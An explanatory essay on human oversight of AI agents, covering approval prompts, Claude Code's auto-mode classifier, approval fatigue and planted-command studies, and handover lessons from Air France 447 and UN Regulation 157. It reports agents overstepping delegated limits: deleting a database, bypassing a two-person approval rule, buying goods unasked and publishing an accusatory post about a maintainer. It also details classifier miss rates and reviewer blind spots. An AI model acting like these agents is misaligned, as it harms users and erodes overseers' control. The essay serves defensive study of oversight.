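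Each agent attempted each task only once. If the two agents were equally good and the attempts were independent, a gap of at least six tasks would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. Five of the constrained agent's six extra completions came from seven tasks that involved ambiguous names or several steps. On six routine tasks, the constrained agent completed all six and the other completed five. The researchers deferred the tests that would separate the effects of the three protections.

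The unconstrained agent made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong client's records. The user had permission to make the changes and the data were in the right format, so the application's access controls did not block them. Typed actions can prevent the wrong kind of action, but the system also needs to confirm that the agent has the right target.

Restricting an agent to narrow actions can also make it less useful. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products with agents. Many reduced risk by limiting tools, requiring confirmation or replacing the agent's own plans with fixed workflows, and one said that an agent becomes less valuable as developers limit its tools. This is compatible with the constrained agent's better results in the customer database, because a company can list nearly everything its staff do to a client record,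 while nobody can list every program a coding agent might need to run.

Credentials can be limited in what they permit and how long they last. At PocketOS, a token that covered only web domains would have prevented the deletion. One that expired after 15 minutes would still have left ample time, because the deletion took nine seconds. Expiry helps more when access remains after it is no longer needed. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A separate credential for the bug fix, without the engineer's privileges, would have kept the two-person rule in place.

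Previews and undo let the user review a command's effects rather than the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the files that the agent added, changed or deleted. The agent can also inspect and reverse its own changes, but cannot make them final. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so the system asks before the agent opens a sensitive file.

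The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from users. But YoloFS protects only files on the computer where it runs. It could not have restored PocketOS's database, which was on another company's servers, or recalled an email.

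### Doing more than the user delegated

These controls all limit what an agent can do, which may still be far more than the user wanted. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. The most common type, with 261 cases, was what they call a boundary violation, in which the AI went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. In another, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

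The databases include only publicly reported cases, so the counts do not show how often such failures happen. In 170 of the 261 cases, a person was involved at every step, as when a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin.

An approval prompt before the purchase would probably have stopped the egg order, because the journalist would have seen that the agent was about to buy something. Other mistakes are harder to spot from a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt might have shown only a job number, and the user would have had to know which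 number was theirs. Another user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

### How the phase gets longer in use

Approving every tool call limits each autonomous phase to one action, but many people stop doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) recorded the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

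Turn length increased steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of this rise may come from cautious users leaving before then. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

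Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption can also only cut short a harmful action that approval could have prevented, and few people would have interrupted the PocketOS agent within nine seconds.

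The same study looked at 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Zhong and colleagues found that a much higher share, 40%, of file-misuse cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The two figures are compatible because Zhong and colleagues looked only at cases that had gone wrong or could have, whereas most of the calls in Anthropic's sample were harmless.

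All the usage data come from one vendor, and the results for turn length and supervision come from one product used mainly for programming. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the API calls by whether they were irreversible. The researchers could not inspect those calls by hand because of privacy restrictions, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

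### Automated checks by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, start in auto mode by default.

In auto mode, the harness immediately allows tools that cannot change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that programmers can review them with version control, which keeps a history of the code. But version control does not protect work the programmer has not yet saved to it, and agents destroyed such work in some of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected.

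A second model, the *classifier*, checks most other calls. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence it. Auto mode suspends rules that allow any Python command, because such commands would otherwise skip the check. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to manual approval.

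The software still checks individual calls, but a person may do nothing between making the request and seeing the result, so the autonomous phase now covers the whole turn.

In the tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

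Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment in which auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

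## Do people check what they approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts, because careful reviewers would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless.

When dangerous commands are rare, an approval rate is very little help in judging whether people check what they approve. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of them, and someone who never reads approves 100%. That difference would be hidden by refusals unrelated to safety, such as when a programmer prefers another tool. To tell the two people apart, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous and count how many of those each person refuses, which is simplest to do by planting a dangerous command.

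### The planted-command study

Anthropic published a study of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

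The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check stopped 937 commands and allowed 116. Testers refused 6 of those 116, and adding their refusals to the check would have raised the number stopped to 943. At their usual rate, testers would have refused about 16, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

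Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Fatigue doesn't explain all the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Some of the decline may also come from a difference in which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

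The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was about to change its default to auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. Its article does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so some of the 143 may have refused many commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer protecting a live database might read more carefully, although people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

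The study also cannot show how the checking was distributed, because each session had only one planted command. One tester in seven might read every prompt while the rest read none, or everyone might read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could look for people who read everything, but in the second it would have to change the working conditions.

These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the rate for developers guarding their own work could be well above 13.6%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and it missed a higher share of real cases in Anthropic's earlier tests.

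In one browser game, players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players expected frequent threats and caught about two-thirds of them, while only about a seventh of testers who met a single unannounced threat caught it. The comparison is rough because the players and commands were different.

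### Harm in flagged sessions

The automated check also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

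Part of the gap could exist because the users who kept manual approval did riskier work. Flagging could also distort the comparison, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and six in each ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto sessions could be flagged more often if an attempt that the check blocks also triggers a flag. Anthropic's article does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

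### Why do people reject plans more often than commands?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people check plans more closely.

That may be right, but a plan covers much more work than a command. If a plan leads to 16 commands and a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one rejection is also about 39%. So users could be objecting equally often per unit of work.

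People also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may want a different design, a smaller change or another order of steps, none of which has much to do with safety. A user who rejects a plan for such a reason is still setting goals, since they are deciding on the broad approach, but this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step among the plan's details. Testing that would require planting a dangerous step in a plan, as the August study did with single commands, and Anthropic reports no such test.

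Research on planning gives some reason to doubt that people check what they approve. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's step-by-step plan for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, then followed the agent as it carried out the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: involving people in the planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

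Approving a plan can make people less watchful later. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how developers oversee coding agents and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, developers in the same study also assumed that an agent would follow its plan.

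### Why people miss what they are looking for

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a classic experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and airport security staff. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. Dangerous commands are probably rare too, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage study were irreversible, and most of those were harmless.

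Psychologists distinguish a person's *sensitivity*, how well they can tell a target from everything else, from their *criterion*, how much evidence they need before they report one. When targets are rare, people mainly adopt a stricter criterion, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

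Research on *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal, also predicts that people will overlook rare events. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays in view, so a user who approves a dangerous command usually had time to read it, and displaying the prompt for longer would do little good.

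People also miss errors that are common, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the visible tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Although four of the six tasks had a fault, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

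One plausible reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The code looked finished and the tests had passed, so participants had to look for evidence that it was wrong. Anchoring can add to the effect. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and a permission prompt always shows the agent's choice first.

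Dissanayake and colleagues found that time and skill predicted success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that reviewers' knowledge of the work matters more than their knowledge of the tool. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show who was checking properly.

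A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast attention fades.

People sometimes approve actions they earlier said they did not want. The simulated-day experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used participants who did not work in software. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and people who had to approve every action approved those seven 40% of the time. This is partly because they wanted some of those actions, as most were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But participants who wrote their own rules approved 24 of the 56 requests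 for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

That group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a person approved them when asked. Participants still reported a strong sense of control, as they did in the other groups, so users' reports of feeling in control are a poor measure of their actual control.

People who are short of time have a good reason to approve commands without reading them. If a developer gets 200 prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to assess each one, the reading takes 50 minutes. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer will spend about 42 hours reading for each dangerous command. This might be worth it to save a company's database, but the developer would have to read every prompt every day and would almost always find nothing dangerous.

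Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People tend to overstate their good habits, so they probably read less carefully than they report. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from such approvals would stop asking about commands its user no longer reads. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training, where developers could reward an agent for output that tired people readily approve.

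### Fewer and larger decisions

An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Suppose the five include 60% of all dangerous actions, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of those, or 54% of the total. If the other system sends every dangerous action, a tired reviewer might catch only 14%. The paper's results come from a model of fatigue, not from experiments with people, so they show that the effect is possible but not how many actions a reviewer should be sent.

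The evidence from people is less encouraging. In the simulated-day experiment, one group had a model that handled safe actions and referred the rest to the participants. That group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. However, the study took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop.

Larger decisions give the reviewer more context, but also more to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly, using a record of its completed work. Half the answers were wrong. A redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants found errors faster with it but were only slightly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared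 with 35 of 48 with the ordinary display. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since the display repeated the agent's mistakes about which requirements it had met.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing plans beforehand and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. Flagging fits the evidence on attention reasonably well, because visible warnings make people look. Users could also review reversible changes together afterwards and be prompted individually only for actions they cannot undo. Flagging works only if the flags are accurate and remain uncommon.

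### Planted test cases

Employers could use planted commands to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their performance. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the image was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea in four experiments in which people searched for letters. In all four, planting targets improved detection of real ones. In the last experiment, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the kind of target planted often and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the kind planted rarely, though the second increase could be chance. People had learned to look for particular shapes, so a developer who sees many fake deletion commands might get better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords.

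Planted targets can also lead to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared them with having two people examine every image, keeping the total workload the same. With planted targets, people found more of the simulated tumours in the more realistic experiment but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling images with tumours from those without. More false alarms are a serious problem in cancer screening. They matter less when people review an agent's commands, because refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database.

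This remedy may require too many fake prompts to be practical. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. For fake prompts to make up 25% of the total, a developer with 200 real prompts a day would need about 67 fake ones, probably more than most would tolerate.

Measuring a reviewer's performance takes far fewer planted commands. With one a day for 20 working days, a reviewer who catches 14% would catch about three on average, and one who catches 90% would catch about 18. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a poor score with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

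Feedback may help even without planted cases. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the next three, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this rise, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

### Required reasons and second reviewers

Requiring people to explain an approval is meant to make them think about the decision rather than approve by reflex. Mitchell and colleagues propose, for example, asking reviewers which assumption their approval rests on, or having them record their own view before they see the agent's. They acknowledge that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

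People can give a written reason for a verdict without having properly checked the work. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment explained every verdict, and some accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan seemed reasonable. They wrote these explanations after deciding, so committing to a view beforehand could still help. Just slowing people down seems less promising, since Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

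Breaks could limit the decline during a session, but in Anthropic's study they would at best have kept testers near the 17% they started at.

A second human reviewer would also add little if both people review as the testers did. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 of them to match the automated check's 89%. Real reviewers are not independent, because people tend to miss the same things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including having people search in pairs and slowing their responses. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues describe the wider evidence on pairs as mixed, with at least one study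 finding a benefit.

An automated check makes a better second reviewer because it doesn't tire and it caught 800 commands the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, but they were reading a long run of mostly harmless prompts. A person who sees only the few actions the check flags as doubtful, with time to investigate each one, might do much better, though Anthropic's study did not test that arrangement.

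## Can a person take control back when the phase ends?

A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, but a car or an aircraft keeps moving while it hands over control. The person has limited time to notice the request, work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. A mistake in an early step spoils the later ones, so a driver who misreads the traffic can react quickly and still cause a crash.

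### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people are often poorly prepared to take over. It dealt mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, where designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator with the rest, including the rare emergencies. Because the machine did the routine work, operators got less of the practice that had kept their skills fresh.

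An operator who has only watched a machine for months may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around it. If the process then responds oddly, the out-of-practice operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control. Operators also usually take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

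The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time and acts on very little information. The automation can make this worse by correcting for a fault, which hides it until the automation can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

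Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. Bainbridge's last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience of intervening.

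The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and some of their findings count against its conclusion. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when weather or other outside conditions were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had a problem. The autopilot may have freed them to think. Automation can therefore help a person prepare for a problem if it keeps working while they do so.

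*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) quotes a later version of Bainbridge's argument, the researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when they need to. Reliable automation can still be worth having. Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands back control once in 1,000 hours, and pilots mishandle 1% of these handovers. That makes one mishandled handover per 100,000 hours. A better autopilot hands back control once in 10,000 hours, but its pilots are out of practice and mishandle 5% of handovers. That makes one per 200,000 hours, which is half the original rate. The better autopilot would be worse overall only if its pilots mishandled more than 10%.

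### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot said "I have the controls" almost at once, then pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes later.

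An alarm alerted the crew to the handover immediately, but they had trouble understanding it. Monitoring software had detected the sudden drop in measured speeds, but the screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some automatic protections, and not the cause. The copilots realised within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speed readings, but never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

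The pilots also lacked practice. Crews did not normally fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small, and their training did not make up for this. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours and the more experienced copilot over 6,500, but such totals include many hours flown by autopilot.

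The stall warning became misleading. It cut out when the measured speed fell too low for the system to treat its data as valid, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The BEA had to infer what the pilots were thinking from recordings, and it suggests several possible reasons why the copilot kept pulling up. It has better evidence that other crews were confused in similar situations. Crews who lost their speed readings in cruise also failed to perform the emergency manoeuvre, and most of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. But they kept roughly to their flight path and came to no harm. The A330's controls would have kept the aircraft nearly level for a time if the pilot had made only small corrections to the wings. Bainbridge had recommended drilling simple responses like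 this until they are automatic, to give operators time to work out the fault.

### What the rules require of a car

In *conditional driving automation*, which the engineering organisation SAE calls Level 3, a car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver can attend to something else but has to resume driving when the car signals. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver remains responsible throughout. A Level 4 car does not need a driver to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for.

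The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for one kind of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h and may also change lanes. The driver can switch it on only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The phase then ends as follows:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, using a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. It also shuts down any film or game on its built-in screens.
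2. The car keeps driving while it waits. After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or a similar physical signal.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

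After a severe failure, the car is allowed to start the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, so the regulation does not rely on the driver as an emergency backup.

When the car can predict that it will be unable to continue, for example because its motorway exit is coming up, it must signal the person to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if nobody responds. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop at the intended braking rate, so it must signal at least 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 525 metres. When the problem is unexpected, such as sudden rain or a load falling from a lorry, the car must signal as soon as it detects the problem.

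The car also has to check that the driver is present and able to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over.

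### Holding the wheel and driving well

The car must normally wait at least those 10 seconds before it begins to stop, but this is not evidence that a driver will be ready by then. A driver can grip the wheel in a moment without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside. The Air France copilot similarly took the controls at once but lost control within a minute. An experiment that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel therefore measures only the quickest part of a takeover. To learn whether the person is driving well, researchers have to keep recording steering, speed and glances at the mirrors after that. Overcorrection is one thing to look for, since Bainbridge's comparison of operators suggests that someone out of practice tends to overcorrect.

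Regulation 157 partly makes this distinction. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead. However, a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic. A driver holding the wheel can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough.

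Governments are now arguing about the same point in newer rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the regulations cover cars with and without a person who can take over. One of the two texts, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them.

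According to the document tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes in October 2026. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and could take full control again if the driver is not controlling it safely. The proposals would also replace the test of touching the wheel with a requirement that the driver be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.

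A gradual transfer lets the driver show that they can drive before the car stops helping. But the car's software has to assess the driver, and it could be wrong. Suppose the software has misidentified an exit lane as the main road, and the driver steers hard to correct the car's path. If the assessment relies on the same error, the software might classify the correction as unsafe driving and resist it. The proposals would require the car to respond to a driver's request to switch the system off, but the car could still cancel the handover if its software assessed the driver as not ready.

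### Why carmakers withdrew their systems

The two best-known Level 3 systems were expensive options on luxury cars. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 and brought it to the United States in late 2023. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

Mercedes has since left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. Dnistran reported in January, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, that this removed the only eyes-off system available to private buyers in the United States. BMW also decided to drop its system from the updated 7 Series due in late April, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the updated EQS too, and noted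 that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its own system in 2025.

The companies' reasons are mainly commercial. BMW cited weak demand and limited benefit to customers, and its head of research and development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. According to S&P Global, the systems also disappointed buyers by regularly deactivating. The hardware was elaborate too. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* lists cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, a laser scanner, a constantly updated map and a 5G connection.

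TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that cost and demand only partly explain the withdrawal, and that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. The two explanations are connected, because low speeds and separated motorways make a handover easier but also restrict the system to a few trips and make it switch off often. No maker has reported withdrawing a system because drivers crashed after taking over, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about how dangerous the handovers were.

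Carmakers are now moving from Level 3 to both lower and higher levels of automation. BMW and Mercedes are focusing for now on advanced Level 2 systems. Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless Level 4 car in Abu Dhabi, according to WardsAuto.

### Three ways to end a phase

A designer can have the machine return control immediately, return it after a warning, or stop safely without the person's help.

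| Design | What the machine needs | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Return control at once | A stable state to hand over, and an alarm that identifies the fault | Attention already on the task, and recent practice |
| Return it after a warning | The ability to keep working safely until the person is ready | To be awake, in position and able to catch up in the time allowed |
| Stop safely without the person | A safe state within reach at every moment, and enough working equipment to get there | Nothing during the stop, though someone has to deal with the stopped machine |

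Regulation 157 combines a warning with an automatic stop. The Air France autopilot returned control immediately because its speed readings were unreliable, which left little alternative. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. In Bainbridge's view, engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

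The three designs suggest that, in general, a phase should end only in a state that a person can take over or leave alone. A person can take over if the state stays safe for longer than a realistically slow person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. If a car would leave its lane 5 seconds after it stopped steering, and some drivers need 15 seconds to understand the traffic, the car has to keep steering for at least another 10 seconds. A state that people can leave alone stays safe even if nobody intervenes. This rule often makes the autonomous phase longer, because the machine has to continue until it reaches one of these states.

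An aircraft in the air has no state that the crew can leave alone, since even after a go-around it has to land before its fuel runs out. The first such state is a standstill on the ground, and even then the crew may have to move the aircraft off the runway.

A car can stop within seconds, but if it stops in the middle lane of a fast motorway, it endangers everyone behind it. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so that it has a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. The car has to find the least dangerous stopping place available, which may not be safe.

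A designer can often build a safe stopping point into database work. Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format and reaches its time limit after 6,000. If the changes form a single *transaction*, the database makes either all of them permanent or none. Stopping early then restores the old records, and nobody has to take over in a hurry. If the agent instead saved each record permanently as it went, the database now holds two formats, and software that expects one may fail on the other. Pausing the agent mid-transaction can also do harm, because the unfinished transaction may lock records that other people need.

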